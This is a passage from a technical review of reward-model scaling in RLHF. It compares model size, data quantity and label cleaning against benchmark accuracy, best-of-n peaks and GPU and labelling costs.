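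The dialogue formula also covers only one goal. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons about harmlessness, and a reward model trained on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Larger models were better at learning both. When the team increased the weight on harmlessness tenfold, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one. So the 0.5 points per doubling may understate the benefit of a larger model for a developer who wants one reward model to judge several goals.

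### Fifteen million pairs from a forum

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used far more comparisons than anyone had bought from labellers. They paired answers to the same StackExchange question and treated the one with more net votes as better. This gave about 15 million pairs. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs in a single pass, and measured the pairwise logistic loss on test sets from other sources.

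The results depended heavily on the kind of test. On pairs where one response contained a planted error or went off topic, loss fell as a power law for all three model sizes. On questions with checkable answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any test set. The 7-billion model improved weakly on one coding set and on instruction following, but got worse on a harder coding set and on graduate-level science questions. Only the 72-billion model improved throughout. Data and parameters therefore can't be traded at a simple rate, because no amount of extra forum data makes up for the missing parameters in a small enough model.

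On preferences between open-ended answers, more data didn't lower the loss at any model size. In some cases the loss rose, though accuracy may not have fallen with it. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to style. Their models learned very early to favour longer answers. Accuracy started at 82% on pairs where voters preferred the longer answer and 57% on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Further training mostly improved accuracy on the second group, and the models relied less and less on length. This lowered their scores on test labels that favoured longer answers. Once the team adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on the human-labelled sets, but more data still didn't help.

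In the same study, the team also measured the effect of model size more cleanly, by training ordinary reward models on three public preference datasets without the forum pairs. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using a 72-billion-parameter model instead of a 7-billion one. I calculated the changes from the published accuracies.

| Test set | Trained on about 7,000 pairs | About 100,000 | About 800,000 |
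|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices between chatbot answers | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | +6.7 | +6.8 | +11.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | −1.1 | +1.0 | +0.4 |

Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters is 3.4 doublings, so each doubling added 0.4 to 0.6 points on people's choices between chatbot answers. That is very close to what the dialogue formula gives with natural logarithms. On the knowledge questions, each doubling added 2.0 to 3.3 points, more than in the summarization study. This fits the idea that size helps most where a reward model has to know or check something, but that idea doesn't explain the mathematics results, where the larger model hardly helped.

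The table doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the three datasets also differ in many other ways. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 63.2% accuracy on people's choices with 100,000 pairs from one source, and 63.3% with 7,000 pairs from another.

Training first on the forum pairs partly made up for having fewer comparisons. With that training and the 7,000-pair dataset, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted people's choices with 66.7% accuracy. Without the forum training, the same model reached 65.1% with 100,000 pairs and 68.1% with 800,000. The forum training raised accuracy by 1.9 points for the 72-billion model and 1.6 points for the 7-billion one, so it didn't narrow the gap between sizes. This is further evidence that the preliminary training used by Bai and colleagues isn't why size looked unimportant in their study.

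### More prompts against more responses per prompt

Neither exchange rate distinguishes a comparison on a new prompt from another comparison on an old one. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested the difference in *Does RLHF Scale?*, using about 11,000 mathematics questions. In one series they used all the questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. In the other they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions upward from an eighth of the full set. The series overlap in total size. For example, 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each and 1,375 questions with 40 each both give 55,000 labelled solutions.

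Training sets with more questions consistently produced better reward models than equally large sets with more solutions per question. The team judged the reward models by the solutions they picked, and the gap was wider when they picked from 64 solutions than from 4. Prompt variety seems to matter more as optimization gets stronger.

The labels in this experiment recorded only whether each solution was correct, not which of two solutions a person preferred. With that reservation, the result supports the earlier suspicion that Aouad and colleagues would have found higher peaks if they had spread their comparisons over more prompts.

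Hou and colleagues also used reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters to train a 9-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Before this training, the policy's average score on five benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, was 50.7. With four sampled responses per prompt, it rose to 52.3 under the smaller reward model and 53.5 under the larger. With sixteen responses, the scores were 53.0 and 53.6. On AlignBench, which they used to test general preferences, excluding mathematics and reasoning, training with the smaller reward model gave clearly better results. They suggest that the larger one overfitted noise in the preference labels, but they didn't check this.

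### Whether a point of accuracy raises the peak

These exchange rates are useful only if higher accuracy leads to higher gold reward. It does in the simple model from the last section, which assumes correct labels and normally distributed errors. At the rates in the summarization study, doubling the data would raise accuracy from 70% to 71.1%, which would increase the best-of-n gain by about 5%. Doubling the size of the reward model would raise accuracy from 70% to 71.8% and increase the gain by about 8%. Accuracy would translate into gold reward just as directly if equal loss meant equal robustness, but several earlier results count against that hypothesis.

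Some evidence does link a reward model's accuracy on people's choices to the quality of the answers it picks. Wang and colleagues used six of their 72-billion-parameter reward models, three with the forum head start and three without, to pick the best of 64 answers from a fixed policy. An AI judge then scored the picks on the Arena Hard benchmark. The six models rank in the same order by this score as by their accuracy on people's choices. The two orders differ on another benchmark, Alpaca Eval, when the scoring corrects for length, and the most accurate reward model comes fourth. Six reward models at one value of n are limited evidence, but their accuracies spanned only about four points, so even small differences seem to have mattered on Arena Hard.

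Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, come closer to comparing accuracy with the position of a peak. They generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and had two reward models score them. They then damaged the reward models' input by hiding the question, replacing it with the wrong one, or showing the answer alone in a different format. This lowered accuracy without changing the reward models or the answers.

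| Reward model and input | Pairs ranked correctly | n with the most correct picks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork (4 billion), full input | 81.2% | 256 (the limit) |
| Skywork, answer alone | 79.9% | 256 (the limit) |
| Skywork, question hidden | 79.2% | 256 (the limit) |
| Tulu 3 (8 billion), full input | 74.1% | 64 |
| Tulu 3, question hidden | 69.8% | 96 |
| Skywork, wrong question | 63.9% | 8 |
| Tulu 3, wrong question | 61.3% | 16 |
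| Tulu 3, answer alone | 58.1% | 4 |

Lower accuracy tended to go with an earlier peak. Only the decline in the last row is clearly larger than sampling error, so the other peaks below 256 may be partly due to chance. The smaller of the two reward models was also the more accurate, but published models differ in other ways besides size.

The best-known evidence on the other side is *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). They trained reward models to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers, and saved them at many stages of training. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then trained three small T5 policies against these reward models with PPO. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, never from the most accurate one.

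This result counts against a close link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces, but it doesn't show that moderate accuracy is better. If accuracy had no effect and a team tried twenty reward models, the most accurate would produce the best policy only one time in twenty, and a "moderately accurate" one would nearly always produce the best one. The models that judged the finished policies were only 70%, 78% and 71% accurate, hardly better than the best reward models under test. The team also stopped any run that moved too far from its starting policy, so the experiment couldn't find peaks beyond that distance.

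*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* cites three earlier experiments in which more accurate reward models failed to produce stronger policies. It argues that reinforcement learning also needs scores that are well spread out, which fits two of the three tasks that Chen and colleagues studied. The reward models behind the best policies gave more variable rewards for relevance and completeness, but less variable ones for factuality. However, Chen and colleagues measured variation over a training run, which isn't the same as the spread among answers to one prompt. Hou and colleagues found that, with the same reward models, PPO gained much less from extra sampled responses than best-of-n did. Accuracy may be a better guide to best-of-n results than to reinforcement learning results.

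Accuracy may also understate the benefit of size. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and trained reward models of every size on each. They optimized policies against a reward model from one half and scored the results with one from the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the independent score was lower. Larger reward models were more robust, even though size adds little accuracy in the team's own formula. This is consistent with the 2022 result that size mainly reduces β, the coefficient for errors on unfamiliar responses, which a test on familiar responses would largely miss. However, both halves came from the same crowdworkers, so the two reward models could share the same mistakes.

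### Errors at the top of the ranking

Best-of-n gives a precise reason why accuracy can mislead. Let $u$ again be a response's position in the proxy's ranking, from 0 to 1, and let $Q(u)$ be the average gold reward of responses at that position. Since the best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, its expected gold reward is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,nu^{n-1}\,du.$$

As $n$ grows, the weight moves towards $u = 1$, and only the top of the ranking matters. Gui and colleagues prove that if $Q$ never falls as $u$ increases, $V$ never falls as $n$ increases. So $V$ can peak and then fall only if the proxy places worse responses above better ones, on average, somewhere in its ranking.

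Such a fault can have almost no effect on measured accuracy. Suppose two reward models rank everything identically except the top 1% of responses, where one makes serious mistakes. A random pair includes one of these responses only about 2% of the time, so the two accuracies can differ by at most 2 points. But the best of 64 draws comes from the top 1% about 47% of the time, and the best of 256 about 92% of the time. In the summarization study, doubling the model size or quadrupling the data raised accuracy by roughly 2 points. A gain of that size could come from fixing the errors that best-of-n exploits, or from improving a part of the ranking that it never reaches.

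Gui and colleagues examined 13 real reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using each model to choose among n responses, with n up to 32. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, responses in the top eighth of the ranking were worse than average. One 7-billion-parameter reward model did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 points of correctness by n = 32. For three others, any selection made results worse. One of those three was Nemotron-340B, by far the largest of the four models, which lost 7.6 points.

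The team also tested which measures could predict when a limit on n would help. For each combination, they chose a limit using half the data and checked it on the other half. The limit clearly helped in 9 of 130 tests. Given one case where the limit helped and one where it didn't, they could identify the first about 97% of the time using ordinary accuracy and about 98% using their own measure of the top of the ranking. That difference is well within sampling error.

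This result suggests that accuracy is a better guide than the theory implies, but the test conditions were favourable. Gui and colleagues measured accuracy on the same task and the same policies' responses that they later optimized over, with correct answers as labels, whereas a developer usually has only accuracy against human labels on a general collection of prompts. Their 65 combinations also differed widely in accuracy, which made them easier to rank than similar reward models would be. When Raychev and colleagues compared saved versions of a single judge, the most accurate one didn't produce the best policy. Large differences in accuracy probably predict the peak, at least under best-of-n, but the one or two points gained from a single doubling are a much less reliable guide.

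Measuring accuracy separately on pairs where both responses score highly is an inexpensive improvement. When Bai and colleagues did this, accuracy fell as they raised the minimum score. They give three possible reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and two responses that both score highly tend to be close in quality. More comparisons between strong responses would help with the shortage in the training data far more than comparisons between average ones.

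## Errors in real preference labels and what cleaning them has gained

Nobody knows what share of the labels in a real preference dataset is wrong, unlike in experiments where researchers flip a known share at random. Estimates based on how often people agree on a label depend heavily on assumptions.

### From agreement to errors

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite two agreement rates as evidence of noisy labels. (Several members of the team later worked on *WorldPM*.) OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of pairs, and the other rate is the 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers. If both people make independent mistakes at the same rate ε, their agreement rate $A$ satisfies

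$$2A - 1 = (1-2\varepsilon)^2.$$

The right-hand side is the factor by which random errors reduce the value of a label, so about $1/(2A-1)$ real labels match one clean label. At 72.6% agreement, the error rate is 16% and a clean label is worth 2.2 real ones. At 63%, the error rate is 25% and a clean label is worth 3.8. But if Anthropic's researchers were always right and only the crowdworkers made mistakes, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%, and a clean label would be worth about 15 of their labels.

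Some disagreement between labellers reflects real differences in preference rather than error. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, two people chosen at random will disagree 48% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model represents this split by giving A a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. The labels in favour of B keep the lead that small, so changing them to favour A would teach the reward model that A is far better.

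*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to separate labelling errors from differences in taste. Annotators checked facts with a search engine, ran code and followed written guidelines for each pair. The team treated the resulting labels as correct, divided the pairs into objective and subjective ones, and measured how often other labelling procedures gave the same label.

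| Procedure | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar verified pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

People without AI tools mislabeled 19% of the objective pairs, where taste should matter little, and only 5 percentage points more of the subjective ones. So most of their errors look like ordinary mistakes, which better tools can reduce. By the rule for random errors, raising accuracy on objective pairs from 81% to 93% makes each label worth 1.9 times as much. This estimate may be optimistic, because the reference labels came from annotators who used AI tools and the procedure in the last row had verified labels to imitate.

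### What an automatic detector flags

Pan and colleagues estimated noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source library that looks for labels that a model's predictions contradict.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

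The 39% error rate that Pan and colleagues report for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, seems to apply to labels on single responses rather than to comparisons. They count 321,600 samples in a dataset of about 160,000 pairs, which suggests that they split each pair and labelled the chosen response good and the rejected one bad. A rejected response can be excellent if the other one was even better, so a wrong "bad" label doesn't mean the comparison was wrong.

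This alone can produce a high rate. Suppose every comparison is correct, and a detector measures the quality of every response exactly. It flags any response in the better half that isn't labelled "good" and any in the worse half that is. Two random responses fall in the same half with probability one half, and when they do, the detector flags one of them. It therefore flags a quarter of all responses. Real detectors also make errors in measuring quality, which adds to the count.

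HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF rate each response separately, so the method suits them better. But a low rate of flagged labels only means that the labels are predictable. If an AI judge always overrated long answers, a detector could learn that pattern and flag nothing.

### Bias that more data can't average out

Let $r$ be the true reward and suppose that labellers respond to $r + b$, where $b$ is a bias such as a liking for length. They choose the first response with probability

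$$\sigma\big((r_1+b_1)-(r_2+b_2)\big).$$

The pairwise logistic loss is lowest when the reward model reproduces these probabilities. Apart from a constant, its score is therefore

$$\hat r = r + b + e,$$

where $e$ is the error left by limited data and limited model size. More comparisons and more parameters reduce $e$, but they leave $b$ where it was. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal $b$ if the test labels share it.

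With enough data, a reward model trained on randomly flipped labels still ranks responses correctly if fewer than half the labels are wrong. When labels are biased, even a perfectly fitted reward model scores the worse response higher whenever that response's advantage in $b$ exceeds its deficit in $r$.

An invented example shows what this does to the peak. Let $x$ be the amount of extra length, and let true reward be $2x - x^2$, which has its maximum of 1 at $x = 1$. If labellers add a bonus of $x$, their labels favour $3x - x^2$, which peaks at $x = 1.5$. A policy that fully optimizes a perfect copy of their preferences passes the true peak and ends with a true reward of 0.75. If the bonus is $3x$, it ends at −1.25, below its starting value of 0. Neither a larger reward model nor more comparisons from the same labellers would help.

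The gold-reward experiments can't measure this damage, because $b$ is zero by construction. An experimenter could fix this by adding a length bonus to the gold score when making the labels and leaving it out when measuring gold reward.

Real labels show signs of such a bias. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public datasets. The model trained on 100,000 choices by Arena users was the best at predicting other Arena users' choices, with 69.4% accuracy. But it scored only 58.4% on RM-Bench, which varies the style of responses to test whether reward models still recognize better content. About half of the datasets produced models that scored 70% or more on RM-Bench. The Arena model's low score may mean that Arena users reward style, or that the Arena data contain too little mathematics, code and safety, which RM-Bench also covers.

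In the hardest part of RM-Bench, the worse answer has the more attractive style, so a score below 50% means style usually outweighs content. An earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 88.9% when style favoured the better answer and 42.1% when it favoured the worse one. A 70-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA scored 92.2% and 47.8% in the same two cases.

A larger reward model can also help with this problem. Among Skywork-V2 models trained on the same data, accuracy on the hardest part rose from 54.8% at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.1% at 8 billion. A reward model may rely on style because its labels favor style, or because it can't judge the content well enough. Extra parameters help with the second cause, but RM-Bench scores don't show which cause is responsible.

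### Using reward models to find suspect labels

Wang and colleagues tried to locate the bad labels in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the difference across the ten models. This average, which they called the preference strength, was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels.

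Some pairs had a strength close to zero. In one pair, with a strength of 0.0027, a user asked for help setting up a running routine, and the two responses were slightly different questions about what the user wanted. A pair in which one response gave out a singer's home address and the other refused had a strength of 9.16.

To check the measure, the team relabeled a validation set with GPT-4. Its labels matched the originals on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength.

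Wang and colleagues then divided the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, those trained on the next two were close to chance, and the rest learned useful preferences. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths made those pairs useful as well. The strongest pairs weren't the best training data on their own, because the loss quickly fell almost to zero while the model learned surface patterns. Softening the labels, so that the model was trained toward less than complete certainty, improved the results.

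These tests leave some doubt about whether the lowest fifth consists of mistakes. The team selected those pairs because their labels contradict what the ten models learned from the whole dataset. A model trained on them will therefore learn the opposite pattern, whether the labels are errors or reflect a minority's taste. GPT-4's disagreement with the labels makes errors more likely, but its judgments also reflect particular preferences.

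Flipping by majority vote could also make a systematic error worse. If most labellers favour long answers, all ten models will probably learn to do the same. When a careful labeller then chooses a short, correct answer over a long, wrong one, the pair gets a negative strength and the method flips that correct label.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, filtered HH-RLHF differently, by the size of the score difference regardless of its direction. This removes near-ties instead of suspected mistakes. They had GPT-4 compare 512 of the pairs twelve times each. Among the 20% of pairs with the smallest differences, GPT-4 gave the same answer all twelve times on fewer than 40%, and it matched the original labels less than half the time. Among the 20% with the largest differences, it was consistent on more than half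 and matched the original labels 83% of the time. Relabelling many of the small-difference pairs would therefore achieve little, because even a single judge answers them inconsistently.

Lin and colleagues report that filtering improved the final policies and raised "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that the reward model gives to the preferred response. This average can rise because the model has become more confident, even if its choices are no better. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference* also explains why nobody settles ambiguous pairs by asking more people. Estimating an even split to within ten points at 95% confidence takes 97 labels per pair.

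A reward model can still learn from a near-tie that the two scores should be close. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that such pairs are worth keeping if the training method suits them. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair, and treats agreement among the annotators as a sign of how strong each preference is. This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a common test for reward models, by 3 points over standard training. It also matched the standard result with about 30% fewer pairs, but a developer who normally buys one label per pair would pay for more labels in total because each pair needs several.

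### Small datasets with careful labels

A developer can buy a small dataset with better labels instead of repairing a large one. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs, and its annotators rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A follow-up project, HelpSteer2-Preference, supplemented those ratings with direct choices between responses.

NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter reward model from that project averaged 71.6 on the seven benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used. Only one of the earlier open reward models in their main comparison scored higher, at 73.8. So about 10,000 carefully labelled pairs were enough for a large model to come close to the best of them. HelpSteer2 was also the 7,000-pair dataset that did well in the *WorldPM* experiments.

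The results were much weaker when Liu and colleagues used their own recipe to train a model of at most 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2. The average score was 63.6, compared with 68.8 for UltraFeedback, which has AI labels, and 68.2 for HelpSteer3, which has about 40,000 pairs. Careful labels on a narrow set of prompts may not be enough for tests that cover many subjects, particularly with a smaller starting model.

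Developers can also choose pairs that break a misleading pattern. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs, including data from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The team generated further pairs in which the stronger of two language models wrote the bad response and the weaker one wrote the good response. Without these pairs, the reward model could have scored well by recognizing the stronger model's writing.

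### Cleaning millions of public pairs

Liu and colleagues combined careful labels with a dataset of 40 million pairs, which they gathered from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written at least part of over 99% of the pairs. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 verified labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total.

Language models then labelled many more pairs, with up to eight similar verified pairs in the prompt as examples. The team trained a reward model on these AI labels and tested it on the verified pairs. Where it failed, they looked for similar unlabelled pairs to add in the next round. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, they used the AI judges and two reward models, one of them trained only on human-verified pairs, to sort the remaining millions without human help. The final training set has 26 million pairs.

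An earlier version with 16 million pairs gives the most useful comparison. The table shows the average score on six benchmarks as pairs accumulated over the eight rounds.

| Training data | Start | After round 4 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
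| Same, plus rejected pairs with labels flipped | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

With the original labels, eight rounds of extra data added only 2.2 points, and a further 12 million uncurated pairs added almost nothing. Training on all the public datasets combined gave an average of 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

Filtering changes the mix of prompts as well as the labels, so the gap between 72.2 and 79.0 doesn't isolate the effect of label accuracy. The last row comes closer because it puts the rejected pairs back with their labels reversed, so it covers much the same prompts and responses as the first row. The two sets aren't identical, since the annotators discarded pairs they couldn't decide, but most of the 10.8-point gap between them probably comes from the labels.

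The team also varied how people checked the labels, using three similar sets of pairs. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the score rose by 0.4 points from a starting value of 71.0. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included external tools. Reward models trained on the three sets before the checking had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be due to chance.

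Automatic flipping depends on the quality of the reward models that do it. When the team's two reward models reversed a label, people agreed 92% of the time. They agreed only 57% of the time when an earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model made the reversals, and 60% when the earlier 27-billion-parameter one was added. Flipping labels with these earlier models would have introduced nearly as many errors as it removed.

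Cleaning can also help by favouring relevant comparisons, without changing any labels. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, gave each of 155,577 Arena comparisons a weight that controlled its influence on training. They set the weights by calculating how a small change in each one would affect the trained model's loss on 6,796 trusted comparisons about science, mathematics and code. For a reward model with half a billion parameters, weighting cut the loss on new comparisons of that kind by 15%, to 0.578. This implies an unweighted loss of about 0.68, hardly better than the 0.693 of a model that gives every response the same score. The weights reduce the influence of spam and wrong labels but also favour comparisons on these subjects, and the 15% includes both effects.

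### Whether clean data lets small models beat large ones

Of the eight reward models Liu and colleagues trained, the one with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 on the seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The two models trained on different data, and better data made up for the fortyfold difference in size. Nobody trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the cleaned set, so the comparison doesn't show that size had stopped helping.

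Within the series, larger models did better on the same data. The Qwen3 models' scores rose from 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3 at 8 billion, about 2.2 points per doubling. The Llama models' scores rose from 72.3 at 1 billion to 85.8 at 8 billion, about 4.5 points per doubling. At 8 billion parameters, the Llama model scored 6.5 points higher than the Qwen3 model, about as much as three doublings of a Qwen3 model would add. Any comparison between reward models from different families could therefore reflect the starting model more than size or data.

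High benchmark scores don't guarantee a high peak either. Many benchmarks contain pairs with a clear winner, and the team prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs for verification, so the cleaning may have made the training data more like the tests. The team's own policy training is better evidence. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks.

| Reward model used in training | Llama 3.1 policy (8 billion) | Qwen2.5 policy (7 billion) |
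|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork, 8 billion | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork, 27 billion | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3, 4 billion | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama, 8 billion | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The 4-billion-parameter reward model trained on cleaned data produced better policies than the earlier 27-billion-parameter one, by 3.8 and 1.2 points. Reinforcement learning with the earlier 8-billion-parameter model made the Llama policy worse than it had been after supervised training. The newer models had far more comparisons as well as cleaner ones, so the table doesn't separate the two effects. It also covers only finished policies, so it doesn't show whether any of them had passed its peak.

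The team tested best-of-n on tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. The Skywork-V2 models kept picking better answers as n increased, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on graduate-level science questions. But 32 responses correspond to only 2.5 nats, and Coste and colleagues had trouble seeing overoptimization even at 8.4 nats when labels were clean, so the peaks probably lie beyond the range of the test.

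Pan and colleagues (2026) varied both reward-model size and label cleaning, but used artificial errors. They flipped 20% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and trained reward models either normally or with a method that drops labels inconsistent with those of similar responses. The table gives the squared error on clean test labels (lower is better).

| Qwen2.5 model | Ordinary training | With filtering |
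|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.087 | 0.066 |
| 14 billion | 0.083 | 0.061 |
| 72 billion | 0.078 | 0.056 |

Filtering lowered the error by about 0.02 at every size, roughly twice as much as moving from 7 to 72 billion parameters did. The smallest model with filtering beat the largest without it, which supports the Skywork claim, but the largest with filtering was best. Llama 2 models showed the same pattern. However, the team kept the language models frozen and trained only a small network on top of them, so the larger models had little extra capacity to memorize wrong labels. A fully trained 72-billion-parameter model might gain either more or less from filtering.

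The effect on policies was smaller. Training reward models on filtered labels raised the safety score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy from 0.727 to 0.745 on one benchmark, from 0.217 to 0.268 on another and from 0.658 to 0.684 on a third. Pan and colleagues stopped after 20 training steps to avoid overoptimization, so it is unclear whether cleaner labels would have raised the peak or delayed it.

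## What each input costs and how to divide a fixed budget

In the experiments above, cleaner labels sometimes improved a reward model more than a tenfold increase in size did. Which one to buy also depends on their prices, which can differ by a factor of a thousand. The prices below come from published sources. The budgets are calculated from those prices, and nobody has tested them.

### A cost model with three terms

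Suppose a developer buys $M$ comparisons. For each one, the developer spends $s$ to find a prompt and generate two responses, then collects $k$ labels at $c$ each. The data then cost $M(s+kc)$.

The cost of computing depends on how many arithmetic operations the reward model performs. For each token it reads (a word or part of a word), a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so scoring takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Training must also work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much again, so it needs about 6. Let $N$ be the number of parameters, $t$ the number of tokens in a comparison, $S$ the number of responses scored during optimization and $u$ the number of tokens in each. If a GPU performs $F$ operations a second and costs $g$ a second, the total for one training pass is

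$$M(s+kc) + \frac{g}{F}\left(6NMt + 2NSu\right).$$

The cost of labels doesn't depend on the reward model's size, nor does the cost of scoring depend on how many comparisons the developer bought. The formula leaves out the cost of generating the responses and training the policy because the developer pays for both with any reward model. Policy training does cost more, however, when true reward peaks later.

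### Prices for labels and GPUs

Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs about \$1 or more in 2026, and sometimes above \$10 per prompt. A label from a strong language model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent.

Earlier prices for human labels were mostly lower. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates 67 cents per comparison by applying Google Cloud's rate of 11 cents per 50 words to a 304-word task. It estimates 6 cents for a label from GPT-4. The crowdworkers in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) earned \$18 an hour, and 6,000 rankings and ratings cost \$1,000, or 17 cents each. Liu and colleagues estimate that the Skywork labels cost 10 to 70 cents per pair, though some of the authors labelled pairs without pay. Each label took ten seconds to five minutes.

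In *HRLAIF* (2024), paying three people to judge a pair cost ¥6.3, or ¥2.1 per label. An AI labeller handled a prompt with nine responses for ¥0.32. That is less than ¥0.01 for each of the 36 possible pairs, about 1/700 of the human cost per pair.

Expert prices are harder to find. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* explicitly leaves them out of its estimate, along with the cost of training annotators. The examples below assume \$25, the price of fifteen minutes with a specialist who charges \$100 an hour.

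Computing is usually priced by the hour on an NVIDIA H100, a GPU common in AI data centres. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at \$2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October price at \$2.74 for completed rentals and a median of \$3.53 for advertised ones. Amazon's prepaid blocks cost \$5.97, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated this October). These prices can change quickly; SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise early in 2026.

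### A hundred thousand comparisons

We assume 100,000 comparisons of 1,000 tokens each, counting the prompt and both responses, and a GPU that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's nominal peak.

| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPU-hours | 3.3 | 29 |
| Training cost at \$2.74 an hour | \$9 | \$80 |
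| Training cost at \$5.97 an hour | \$20 | \$174 |
| Human labels at \$1 | \$100,000 | \$100,000 |
| AI labels at 1 cent | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

At the lower GPU price, training the larger model costs \$71 more, which is the price of 71 human labels. Even AI labels cost about twelve times as much as training the 70-billion-parameter model on them.

Real projects spend more than this on training. A team may need twenty trial runs to find good settings, which would bring the cost of training the larger model to \$1,600. Standard training for a model of that size also needs about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so the team has to rent at least fourteen H100s at once and know how to run them together. Even with these additions, the training cost is still far below \$100,000.

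Training costs become noticeable when a developer has tens of millions of cheap labels. Liu and colleagues stopped at 8 billion parameters because larger models cost more to train and are less practical to deploy, although they acknowledge that 70-billion-parameter models do better. By the same arithmetic, one pass over their 26 million pairs would cost about \$2,400 at 8 billion parameters and \$21,000 at 70 billion.

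To compare \$71 with the price of more data, we need to know how many extra comparisons would match the larger model's gain in accuracy. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters is 3.1 doublings. This adds as much accuracy as multiplying the number of comparisons by 2.75 at the exchange rate Bai and colleagues measured on dialogue, or by 35 at the rate from the summarization study. A developer who starts with 100,000 comparisons would therefore have to buy another 175,000 at the first rate, or another 3.4 million at the second, to get the same gain.

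Both figures extrapolate beyond the model sizes in those studies, and they are for held-out accuracy, not peak gold reward. But at \$1 per human label, the cheaper of the two data purchases costs about 2,500 times as much as the extra training. Training the larger model would therefore still be cheaper even if the exchange rate were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### Scoring makes size expensive

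The developer trains a reward model once but may use it to score millions or billions of responses. The table assumes 1,000 tokens per scored response, including the prompt.

| Task | 8 billion | 70 billion | Extra cost of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a million responses in policy training | 11 GPU-hours | 97 GPU-hours | \$236 |
| Best-of-1,000, one query | 40 GPU-seconds | 350 GPU-seconds | 24 cents |
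| Best-of-1,000, a million queries | 11,000 GPU-hours | 97,000 GPU-hours | \$236,000 |

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) estimates \$0.00013 per sample on an older A100 GPU, a rough check that falls between the \$0.00003 and \$0.00027 the table implies for the two sizes.

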